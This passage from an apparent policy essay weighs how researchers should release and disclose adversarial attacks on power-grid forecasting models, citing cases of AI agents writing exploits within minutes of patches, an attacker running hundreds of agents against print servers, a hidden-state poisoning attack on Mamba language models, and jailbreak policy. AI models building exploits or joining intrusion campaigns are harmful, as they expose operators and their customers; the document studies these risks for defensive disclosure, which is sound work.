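The value of a delay depends on how quickly owners install patches. Suppose a patch is available, exploit code is not, and owners install the patch at a steady rate, so that half of all systems are fixed after *h* days. If it takes *d* days before attackers have working code, the share of systems fixed by then is

$$1-2^{-d/h}$$

The next table applies this to repair times from the Kenna study.

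| Software | Days until half are fixed | Fixed after 1 day | Fixed after 30 days | Fixed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | 22 | 3% | 61% | 94% |
| Average where the patch came before the exploit code | 97 | 0.7% | 19% | 47% |
| Linux and SAP | 900 | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |

These figures are rough because repairs don't proceed at a steady rate, but they show why a month's delay helps far more with a browser that updates itself than with equipment that owners rarely touch. Siemens, which makes industrial controllers among many other products, was near the slow end in the Kenna study, with repairs staying ahead of attacks for only 3 of the 24 months. The analysts nevertheless recommended leaving more time between a patch and the release of exploit code, and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, for adding 30 days.

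A one-day delay has almost no value in any row of the table. Withholding code used to delay attacks by more than a day because writing an exploit took skill and time.

### How fast attackers can now write exploits

In August 2026 the maintainers of cohttp, a web-server library for the programming language OCaml, fixed a flaw that let visitors request files they should not see. The official advisory, OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), records a private report on 11 August, a publicly visible fix on 14 August and a released version on 20 August. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that about ten minutes after he posted the fix for other developers to review, his own web server began receiving requests that matched the flaw. Ordinary users did not get a released fix for another six days.

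The timing alone doesn't prove that somebody had read the fix, because automated scanners routinely try this kind of request on web servers. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. Before studying the patch, he told an AI agent roughly what kind of flaw to look for. One model refused, but another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related flaws, and his agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. He also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4, a much older model, exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions and 7% without them. The agent succeeded mostly because it knew where to look, and even a vague announcement reveals that.

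The cohttp flaw was simple. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports a November test on much harder targets, the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the cores of Windows and Linux. The company gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, only the public advisory and the patch for each of several hundred flaws. The model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. Of the flaws for which it built a working exploit, 80% had no public exploit. The median cost was $25.42.

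Anyday sells access to exploits made this way, so it has an interest in the result. A crash is much less than a working exploit, and the company doesn't say how many of the 200 went further. But it describes in detail one Linux flaw, with no known public exploit, that its system used to take full control of the machine for $48.65. Withholding an exploit would have done little to protect the owners of that machine once the patch was out.

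Attackers also use AI agents to write exploits for disclosed flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign that began on 31 August. One person used hundreds of AI agents to attack software that schools and offices use to manage their printers. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to the security company GreyNoise, and used a cheap open-weight model. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports another system that attacked patched flaws without human input.

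### The race in numbers

It is less clear how far AI has changed the overall speed of attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents the security firm Mandiant's figures for 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure for comparison. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses 495 flaws that the company VulnCheck listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Rapid7's report on the third quarter. On the defenders' side, Tenable (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on breaches, and *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a study by the credit-rating company Moody's.

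| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation | −7 days (2025) | 63 days (2018) | Kutscher; Help Net Security |
| Median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 23% (first half of 2026) | 29% (2025) | Garrity |
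| Exploitation that begins within a week of disclosure | 71% (third quarter of 2026) | | Pogorelec |
| Median time to patch | 43 days | 32 days | Tenable |
| Median time to patch flaws known to be exploited | 87 days | | Poireault |

The attack figures cover different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, so fewer than half of the flaws it counted were exploited within a week, whereas Rapid7 puts the share at 71%. VulnCheck counts every flaw first listed as exploited in the period, including old ones. Mandiant's average is negative because attackers often had an exploit before the vendor had a patch. Whether a researcher later withholds code makes no difference in those cases.

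Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure happened before AI agents could write exploits cheaply. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in six months, but the number exploited within a month of publication held steady at about 200. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from late September, finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

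These statistics can lag, because investigators often find evidence of an attack months later. They also count only what attackers did, and attackers may be capable of much more. A researcher deciding whether to withhold an exploit today should assume that a determined attacker can rebuild it within days of the patch, even if most attackers still don't try. Defenders take weeks or months to install patches, and by Verizon's measure they are getting slower.

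### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer protect users of open-source software, because a rumour is enough for an agent to find the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who also thinks the community needs new processes.

Secrecy also fails when somebody else finds the same flaw. Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, reported on a security mailing list that several groups using language models had independently found the same flaws during an embargo. Suppose another group finds a given flaw once every 60 days on average. A one-week embargo then has an 89% chance of ending before that happens, and a 90-day embargo has a 22% chance. The 60-day figure is invented, but any steady rate of rediscovery makes a long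 embargo more likely to fail than a short one.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now want low- and medium-severity flaws reported in their public tracker, and keep secrecy for the worst ones. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to do something similar, since they are overwhelmed with reports and could handle most of them as ordinary bugs.

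Others still defend embargoes. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), also from Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI can't override a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Specialists still need time to confirm that a reported flaw is real, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves.

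In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) gives an example from his employer, the security company Semgrep. Semgrep had advance notice of a serious flaw due to become public within 24 hours, and used the time to add protections to its product and write to customers. Another company published roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Those six hours matter more as attackers become faster.

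This is a good defence of short embargoes before a fix exists. It is a much weaker defence of withholding exploit code for months after a patch, because an agent can already learn where to look from the patch and the advisory.

### Rebuilding attacks on models

A research paper on an adversarial attack provides the kind of information that a patch and an advisory provide about a software flaw. It describes which kind of model fails and usually how to make it fail. Some papers on grid attacks also include pseudo-code or training settings. An agent that rebuilds such an attack can check its work by running the code on a public simulator or dataset and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls.

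*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tested a closely related skill by asking AI agents to break defences against adversarial examples, most of them for image classifiers. Their agent broke 75% of the defences presented as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 21% of the defences in original code. Untidy research code was thus an obstacle for AI agents in early 2025, as it was for the human reviewers who tried to run code from grid papers.

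Those percentages are probably far too low for today's agents. The task is also harder than rebuilding a published attack, since an agent has to work out where each defence fails. But image classifiers are the most studied target in the field, so agents have many example attacks to learn from. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for attacks on grid models. Judging by the evidence from ordinary software, an agent could probably rebuild many of the simpler attacks on these models, such as a gradient attack on a load forecaster, in hours or days. An attack like Pan and colleagues' would take longer because the adversary needs training, though only on modest hardware.

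If so, withholding the code also hinders operators less than it used to, because their engineers can ask an agent to rebuild it. But rebuilt code helps attackers more than testers. An attacker can see when the code fails and try again, whereas a tester may take the failure as a sign that the model is safe, unless somebody has first checked the agent's code against the published result.

### What an agent still lacks at a physical site

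Besides working code, an attacker needs access to the model's inputs, data about the particular site, and knowledge of how the process behaves, none of which is in a paper about the attack.

AI agents may help attackers gain access. The print-server campaign shows that they can quickly break into hundreds of organisations when a vulnerable server is reachable from the internet. But a grid's measurements usually travel over networks that an outsider can't reach directly. An agent could probably find a route like the one from the Polish wind farm to the heat and power plant faster than a person could, but it would still need a weak point at every stage.

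Site data are harder to replace with general ability. An agent can't work out from published research which meters feed a particular forecaster, which lines are out of service today, or what range of values the control room will accept. Somebody has to steal that information, and it goes out of date as the grid's layout changes. An agent that has the data could probably read them and adapt an attack much faster than a human intruder could.

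Knowledge of the physical process is partly public, since textbooks explain how turbines and substations work. The hard part is learning how a particular plant responds without being detected. An agent writing an exploit in a laboratory can fail a thousand times without risk, but on a live grid each failed attempt may trigger an alarm or disconnect equipment. GAN-GRID needed dozens of such attempts against one simulated model.

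An attacker can rebuild the code while still trying to gain access to the target system. If the intrusion takes three months and the code takes a week, withholding the code may not delay the attack at all. Withholding matters more against somebody who already has access, such as a dishonest employee, and for targets that are easy to reach, such as a car's camera, which an attacker can fool by altering a road sign. It may also deter people who would not start without a ready-made tool, though an AI agent can now write one for them.

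### No patch to wait for

The repair figures for ordinary software depend on a repair being available. A vendor corrects the code once and sends the same patch to every customer, and installing it protects them from that exploit. The flaw becomes less useful to attackers as more customers install the patch, and an embargo has an obvious end.

A weak model has no single date when a patch becomes available to everyone who needs it. Two grid companies with the same forecasting software will usually have trained it on different data, so one company's corrected model is of little use to the other. Each has to retrain its own and check that ordinary forecasts haven't become worse. Retraining may also only reduce the weakness, as it did for Pan and colleagues' hardened agent, which survived longer under attack but still had blackouts. Delaying the release of attack code achieves nothing if the operator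 doesn't retrain, and if retraining blocks only half of the attacks that used to work, the delay can achieve at most half of what it would with a complete patch.

Attack code for models may stay useful longer than an ordinary exploit. An exploit for one version of a controller stops working when the owner updates the controller, but a method for calculating harmful inputs can be run again on the next model. This makes releasing the code riskier in the long term, but also more useful to testers.

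Operators can still use a delay for measures other than retraining. They can check the temperatures that feed a load forecast against those from a second weather service, limit how far the model's output can change a schedule without a person's approval, or keep a simpler forecasting method ready as a fallback. Most of these measures take weeks or months, about as long as a traditional embargo, and they work against a whole class of attacks. But operators will start on them only if somebody tells them about the weakness. A researcher who publishes a paper but withholds the code without notifying operators gives attackers the information they need to rebuild it, and may leave operators unaware of the weakness.

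## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

A researcher with working attack code can publish all, part or none of it, and can choose who receives it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication helps defenders more than attackers. It covers AI research in general and considers only how publication affects deliberate misuse, leaving out the other benefits of open science.

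### When publication favours defenders

Publication does less harm if attackers can't use the knowledge, or would get it anyway by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the research but not enough to produce it. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea mostly helps very skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own.

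Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new and they have people who can use it. A fix must also exist and reach the systems that need it. This is often the case for ordinary software, because patches are usually quick to write and easy to distribute. Attackers can also find software flaws more easily than they could make a scientific discovery, so keeping the flaws secret gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing software flaws often improves security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

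Locks offer a contrasting case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which each building had to do separately. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, which no software patch can change. This reason does not carry over to grid models, because an adversarial attack on a grid model exploits a weakness in one company's software. Each condition therefore has to be assessed again for grid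 models.

Packaged tools already provide most of what an attacker needs for a gradient attack on a load forecaster, but a learned adversary like Pan and colleagues' would take more work. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because a state's hackers may need no help when many other people would. They also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

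Few attackers would both need published code to attack a grid model and be able to use it. Activists like SiegedSec probably can't reach the model's inputs, and a group like Sandworm could write its own code or open the breakers instead. That leaves dishonest employees, and intruders who understand networks but not machine learning. AI agents reduce the number of such attackers further, because people who use agents need less help from published code. But the attackers who would still need it are already close to the equipment.

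A plain description of an attack is enough to warn operators that a forecasting model might be vulnerable. To measure how vulnerable their own model is, they need working code and specialist staff, whom few operators have.

Grid models meet the condition about a fix least well, because retraining is only a partial fix and each operator has to do it separately, much as each building had to change its own locks. But retraining is probably cheaper than replacing locks, and there are far fewer grid operators than building owners. A researcher could list the companies that run large grids and write to all of them, which would be impossible with the users of a web browser.

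### How many operators would have to test

Whether such partial fixes outweigh the help to attackers depends on how many operators use the code. In an invented example, forty grid operators each face 0.02 attempted attacks on a model a year, or one every 50 years, and half of all attempts succeed. Together they suffer 40 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.4 successful attacks a year. A researcher then releases attack code. Operators that test with it and fix what they find cut the attackers' success rate against them from 0.5 to 0.2. The rate stays at 0.5 for the other operators.

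| Operators that test | Successful attacks a year, if attempts stay the same | Rise in attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.28 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 40 | 0.16 | 150% |

If ten operators test, the gain disappears once attempts rise by about 18%. If thirty test, attempts would have to rise by about 82%. In general, if a share *u* of operators test, and testing prevents a share *c* of the attacks that would have succeeded against them, the break-even rise is

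$$\frac{1}{1-uc}-1$$

Here *c* is 0.6. The total reduction depends only on the product of *u* and *c*, so thirty operators that lower the success rate to 0.4 achieve the same reduction as ten that lower it to 0.2. The case for release therefore depends largely on uptake by operators. Researchers can increase uptake by supplying complete files and clear instructions, which many releases of grid research code lack.

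An 18% rise is one extra attempt about every seven years across all forty operators. That is too small to detect in the records, so neither side of the dispute could later show that it was right. The effects are also uneven, because at break-even with ten operators testing, those ten suffer about half as many successful attacks as before, while the other thirty suffer 18% more.

The example assumes that released code makes attacks more frequent but no more likely to succeed. If ten operators test and the code raises the success rate against the other thirty from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain from testing disappears even with no extra attempts. If thirty test, no increase in the success rate against the other ten could cancel the gain, because even certain success against them would leave the total at 0.32. The example also assumes that attackers choose targets at random. If they can tell which operators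 have tested and attack only the others, the total stays at 0.4 until every operator has tested.

The example also ignores timing and the fact that some attackers and operators would have rebuilt the code themselves, and it treats every successful attack as equally harmful. It also leaves out a benefit of release. A vendor could use the code to test its forecasting software and improve it for customers who never test anything.

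No grid operator appears to have published a test that used released attack code, so the number of testers may be closer to zero than to ten. If so, the main reason to make research code public is its value to vendors and other researchers. A researcher who could identify ten willing operators, and gave the code only to them, would get the whole reduction to 0.34 without encouraging anybody else, provided that none of them leaked it.

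### Seven forms of release

| Form | What testers get | Whom it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Code they can run the same day | Nobody | Attackers use it before a fix exists |
| Delayed code | The same code, later | Attackers who can't rebuild it, until the delay ends | Somebody else rebuilds it, or operators do nothing with the delay |
| Gated release | Working code, if they qualify | People who can't show who they are and why they want it | A copy leaks, or the checks keep out honest testers |
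| Code that runs only in a simulator | A working attack on a standard test grid | People who can't adapt it or lack data on the real grid | A capable attacker adapts it, while an operator short of staff does not |
| Code on request | Working code, if the author replies | People unwilling to write to the author | The author loses the files, moves on or misjudges a stranger |
| Restrictive licence | Working code, subject to conditions | People who obey licences | Criminals ignore it |
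| Description without code | A warning and a starting point | People who can't rebuild the attack, even with an AI agent | A badly rebuilt test makes a weak model look safe |

An extreme case of releasing everything at once began in June 2026, when a pseudonymous researcher started posting exploits for flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player, without telling the maintainers first. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* that the collection, called Exploitarium, soon held more than 30 exploits. The researcher argued that beginners learn more from unpatched flaws and can try them without installing outdated software. That may be true, but it doesn't protect the people who run the affected programs.

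Security analyst Ethan Andrews told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting the worst of these flaws, in the libssh2 library. The release may not have caused the attacks, because another researcher had reported the same flaw through the security company VulnCheck, which had also published it. Defenders also benefited, since Andrews wrote and shared 44 rules for detecting attacks.

Full release is easier to defend when the attack is simple and a defence seems achievable. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, describe short phrases that make some language models lose information from text they have just processed. They released their code and argue that determined attackers could discover such weaknesses independently. That is plausible because the simplest version of the attack is ordinary text that any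 chatbot user could type. The team has also built a detector that catches most of these phrases.

A well-known example of delayed release is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse, so it held back the larger versions and released the model in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same. GPT-2 was not attack code, but someone could also rebuild attack code while its release is delayed. A researcher who delays code for a grid attack should therefore base the release date on what operators can do in the meantime.

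When authors release code only on request, they decide who gets it. Grover, a model from the University of Washington, writes fake news so that researchers can study how to detect it. Its makers published the code for building it, but for several months they gave the larger trained models only to researchers who emailed them. They then released those models to everyone. Release on request has a poor but very short record in grid research: Sánchez and colleagues describe two requests, one of which failed.

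Restricting access properly requires rules about who qualifies and someone to apply them, preferably even after the author changes jobs. Zenodo, a public archive for research data, can keep a file permanently while its owner restricts access. USENIX recommended this feature for sensitive material in its 2026 call for artifacts (the code and data behind a paper). Deciding who should get access is easier for grid code than for most software because grid companies are easy to identify, but consultants, small vendors and foreign researchers are harder to judge. Leaks also become more likely as more people get the code. To use another invented figure, if forty recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%.

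Releasing code that runs only in a simulator could protect grids without anyone having to vet who receives it. Veith and colleagues released code of this kind. To use it on a real grid, an attacker would need a good model of that grid, the skill to adapt the attack, and control of real equipment. An operator also has to adapt the code, but already has the grid model. The protection is weaker against the operator's employees, who may have the same model.

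A licence is the weakest barrier to misuse. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) present a tool that alters malicious Android apps so that machine-learning detectors miss them while the apps keep working. In tests on about 70 commercial scanners, the average share that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. They published the code with usage guidelines and a licence that prohibits unethical or harmful use. Somebody who spreads malware is already breaking the law and is unlikely to obey a software licence, but a company's lawyers might hesitate over a word as vague as "unethical". Le Mercier and colleagues state that their code is for defensive research but use the MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

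*DroidBreaker* also shows why researchers want each other's code. Five of the ten earlier attacks it reviews had public code, which allowed Scano and colleagues to check some of them. The original attack from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* produced four altered apps from 100 attempts against one detector, none of which ran properly, and no altered apps against another. It worked much better after repairs, but readers could not have known from the paper alone that it needed them.

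Bader and colleagues described their attacks on grid communications without releasing the attack code, but they provided a simulated environment and recordings. Such additions can help a tester check a rebuilt attack. For an attack on a forecasting model, a researcher could publish altered inputs for a public dataset and the errors they cause in a public model. A tester whose rebuilt attack caused much smaller errors would know it was faulty.

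Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those more freely than the attack. But attackers can learn from defences. When Grover's makers removed every article that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the researchers trained the detector on many new examples. They had a large supply of fake articles for this, whereas a grid operator may have no examples of real attacks on its models.

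The best form of release depends on what else a user would need to carry out an attack. Fully releasing a gradient attack on a load forecaster probably adds little risk, because the main parts are already public and the attacker still has to reach the forecaster's inputs. A learned adversary is a good candidate for simulator-only release. The release should include the training code for the agent it attacks, since Pan and colleagues could not harden some agents without that code. Code already fitted to one company's network should go only to that company. A printable sticker that hides stop signs from a particular car is riskier than any of these and should go to the car's manufacturer first, because the user needs only a printer and a public road.

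### What researchers do in practice

Researchers often release code that is more dangerous than an attack on a simulated grid. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it to attack a stranger's network. Of the 54 papers, 21 (39%) released the source code and another six (11%) printed the prompts that direct the agent. Four (7%) withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons, and 23 (43%) did not mention whether the code was available.

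Half of the papers therefore released something that attackers could use. Of these 27, 70% discussed dual use (the same work can help both attackers and defenders), compared with 44% of the other 27. In groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the gap is real, it may be because authors who publish code expect questions about misuse.

Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers discussed dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricted access or advice on defending against AI agents specifically. By contrast, 91% explained how the researchers had protected their own experiments. Among papers that released neither code nor prompts, the only concrete measure reported was withholding them. Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, so some authors who reported no measure may also have withheld their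 code for safety.

Release rates vary widely across other fields. Lent and colleagues found usable code for 64% of 80 papers on the security of language models. For the rest, the link was missing, broken or led to an empty page. Only 18% of the grid papers that Sánchez and colleagues reviewed supplied code. Researchers therefore release AI agents that can break into networks more often than attacks on grid models, many of which only change numbers in a dataset. The reviews define release differently, and grid data are often confidential, but the figures suggest that a field's habits affect whether researchers release code more than the danger of the code does.

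Lent and colleagues advise researchers to release proof-of-concept code "when appropriate", and otherwise to explain in the paper why they have not. They recommend contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. They also say that researchers who think their code is too dangerous to publish should ask whether the findings should be public at all. They do not define "appropriate", so researchers still have to judge what the attack can do and who would use it.

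### What the main security conferences require

Conferences can press researchers harder than advice can, because they decide which papers to accept. The latest calls for papers from USENIX Security, ACM CCS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, three of the leading conferences, set these rules:

| | USENIX Security 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 | IEEE Symposium 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for reviewers | Required, or authors explain why not | Required if the results depend on it, or authors explain why not | Strongly encouraged |
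| Public code | A condition of acceptance if authors can share it | Expected where legal, ethical and practical | Not a condition of acceptance |
| Exceptions for attack code | "Adversarial risk" | Unfinished disclosure, or danger from releasing an attack too early | None needed |
| Written discussion of ethics | Strongly encouraged | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Required |

Under the 2026 USENIX rules, authors who wanted to withhold code had to convince reviewers that their reasons were justified. If they failed, they had to share the code or the paper would not be published. Authors could be allowed to keep exploits for unpatched flaws private, for example, but USENIX still expected them to publish everything else. ACM CCS similarly encourages authors who can't share everything to supply partial, synthetic or redacted material.

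USENIX has loosened its ethics requirements. For 2026 it required every paper to analyse who might benefit or suffer from the research, or to justify a different approach, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For 2027 it made the ethics appendix optional, although reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. Under the 2027 rules, authors who withhold attack code must explain why in writing, but those who release it have to justify that only if reviewers ask. Happe and Cito doubted that even the stricter 2026 rules would prevent much misuse, because authors could satisfy most of them by describing possible harm without reducing it.

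The IEEE Symposium, by contrast, does not require code, but it expects authors who present new attacks to discuss in detail how somebody could use them for harm. A research ethics committee checks papers that reviewers flag. Happe and Cito report that a fourth leading conference, NDSS, required authors in 2026 to address the possible harm from publishing their research as well as from conducting it.

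Peer review also spreads the code a little. USENIX requires authors to share it with reviewers through anonymous links that do not track visitors, so authors cannot tell who has downloaded it. Reviewers must keep it confidential.

These rules probably cover only some research on grid attacks, because much of it appears in engineering journals. Where the rules apply, computer-security researchers judge whether the "adversarial risk" is real, and they may know little about how a control room works. Authors can give these reviewers better evidence than their own opinion alone by consulting people who know control rooms, as Bader and colleagues did.

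## Telling those affected first, and what the law requires

Whatever form of release they choose, researchers should normally tell someone who can act on the weakness before they tell the public. For ordinary software, there is an established procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. The team behind the 2012 controller exploits deliberately skipped it. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

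### The routine for ordinary software

Spring and Householder (2021), both at CERT/CC, divide the handling of flaws into six areas. For a controller that crashes when it receives a malformed message, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds the crash and notes which versions have it.
2. **Report intake.** The researcher writes privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor doesn't answer.
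3. **Analysis.** The vendor reproduces the crash and works out how serious it is.
4. **Coordination.** The vendor writes a patch, the coordinator looks for other products that contain the same code, and everybody agrees on a date.
5. **Disclosure.** On that date the vendor ships the patch and publishes an advisory. The flaw gets a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.
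6. **Response.** Owners look up the number, check whether they have an affected version and install the patch.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a private report as a head start, because it gives the people responsible for the software time to check the report and choose what to do. A private report has this benefit only if someone is responsible for the software.

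### Where the routine breaks down for models

A grid company that trains a load forecaster on its own records may have no vendor to notify of a weakness. Even if a supplier sold the software, a weakness may affect one customer's model and not another's, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Securing AI*.

An attack built against one operator's forecasting model may also work on models at companies the researcher has never heard of. If the researcher tells only the first operator, the others will be exposed when the paper comes out, but each additional recipient could leak the attack.

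CSET expects responsibility for repairs to move from vendors to users, and recommends that disclosures inform users directly and emphasise protective measures over patches. It also wants those disclosing flaws to make a greater effort to include working exploits. The owner of a model may have to attack it to find out whether it has a flaw, whereas the owner of a controller can usually check a version number. A private warning should therefore include the attack code, even if the researcher never publishes it.

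A CVE number would also be less useful for a model. Spring and Householder considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received such numbers, and distinguished flaws in algorithms from flaws in particular trained models. A number for the general weakness behind gradient attacks would apply to a great many neural networks, so an operator couldn't use it to decide what to fix first, while a number for a flaw in one grid company's forecaster would help only that company. Spring and Householder also found no clear line of communication between the academics who know about flaws in algorithms and the people who run the systems.

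Some companies leave model behaviour out of their catalogue entries. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and directs reports of them to other channels. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a parallel process for "flaws", a broader term for unexpected behaviour that the model's designers did not intend. Under this definition, a researcher could report a forecast that swings wildly after tiny changes in temperature without first deciding whether it is a security vulnerability.

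Without a patch, there is also no obvious date for publication. Suppose a researcher warns forty operators and waits until all have retrained their models. If each has a 90% chance of finishing within six months, independently of the others, the chance that all forty finish in that time is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%. On average, four would not have finished. A fixed deadline, such as the one Lent and colleagues recommend, works better if operators can use the time for something simpler than retraining.

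### Whom to tell instead

If a company supplied the model or the forecasting software, that company is the natural first contact, because it can test the attack on several customers' models and warn its other customers. If the attack alters temperature data, the weather service should also be told, because it can make its data harder to falsify, even though it can't fix the forecaster.

A supplier may not answer researchers who report a flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, allows OpenAI, in some circumstances, to tell third parties or the public without the vendor's consent. Researchers writing to a forecasting company could reserve the same right in their first message.

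CERT/CC, a national response team, now takes reports about AI, five years after Spring and Householder's thought experiment. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. CERT/CC's staff and a specialist AI team review the report. If they think it warranted, they arrange disclosure with the companies affected, and they can also issue CVE numbers. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says that people who report a flaw often tell only one vendor and don't check whether other products share it.

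This is an advance, but the process she describes is designed for developers, vendors and companies that build AI into their products. An operator that trained its own forecaster is none of these in the usual sense, and it is unclear whether CERT/CC would contact forty grid companies about a weakness in a general method. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires every country to name a response team to coordinate disclosure and lets people report anonymously.

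Information-sharing bodies for the electricity sector can reach the security staff of many grid companies at once, which solves the researcher's hardest practical problem. The main one in North America is the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), and Europe has a similar body for energy companies. But those staff mostly deal with intrusions and may never have met the people who train the forecasting models, so the notice should say which team needs to read it.

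Of these groups, only regulators, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in the United States or Ofgem in Britain, can press operators to act, but involving them may make operators less frank about what they find. A sensible order would be to tell the supplier and the national response team first, then operators through the sector body, and the regulator before publication, or sooner if nobody responds.

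### OpenAI's plan for deciding who learns first

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. The process grew out of a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently found both. OpenAI expects such discoveries to increase sharply within months.

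The plan has five stages, which suit a weakness in grid models unevenly:

| Stage | What happens for software | How it would suit grid models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix and use frontier AI models to look for ways around it | Well: one or two operators could retrain their models while researchers attack the new versions |
| 2 | Affected organisations that need time to prepare get a head start | Well: operators could add checks on inputs before anyone has finished retraining |
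| 3 | Responders bring in government | Better earlier, since response teams and regulators know whom to contact |
| 4 | Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | Badly: there may never be a settled fix |
| 5 | After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it | Partly: the guidance would have to describe protective measures, not a patch |

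OpenAI would choose early recipients by their role in protecting others, how long they need to act, and whether they can handle sensitive information. Each would receive only what its job requires, which could be a list of warning signs in network logs or a working exploit. Grid operators would rank high on the first two criteria because they protect many customers and change their systems slowly. The third criterion could exclude small electricity companies with few security staff, which may need the help most. A response team could give these companies the protective measures and share the attack code only with companies able to test with it.

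Under the plan, maintainers make the final decision about who is told. A method for attacking load forecasters has no maintainer, so the national response team would most plausibly have to decide. The plan's rules for changing the timetable would be easier to apply. OpenAI would reconsider the timetable after a leak, an attack or a public patch that revealed the flaw, or if slow repairs were increasing the risk to users. For grid models, slow repairs are the most likely of these.

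OpenAI has left open how long a flaw should be kept secret and how to weigh the benefits of warning many people early against the risk of leaks. It also asks whether governments or operators should ever exploit a flaw to patch a system they own but can no longer log in to. Doing so would be hard to justify in a grid control room, where an untested change can itself disrupt the grid.

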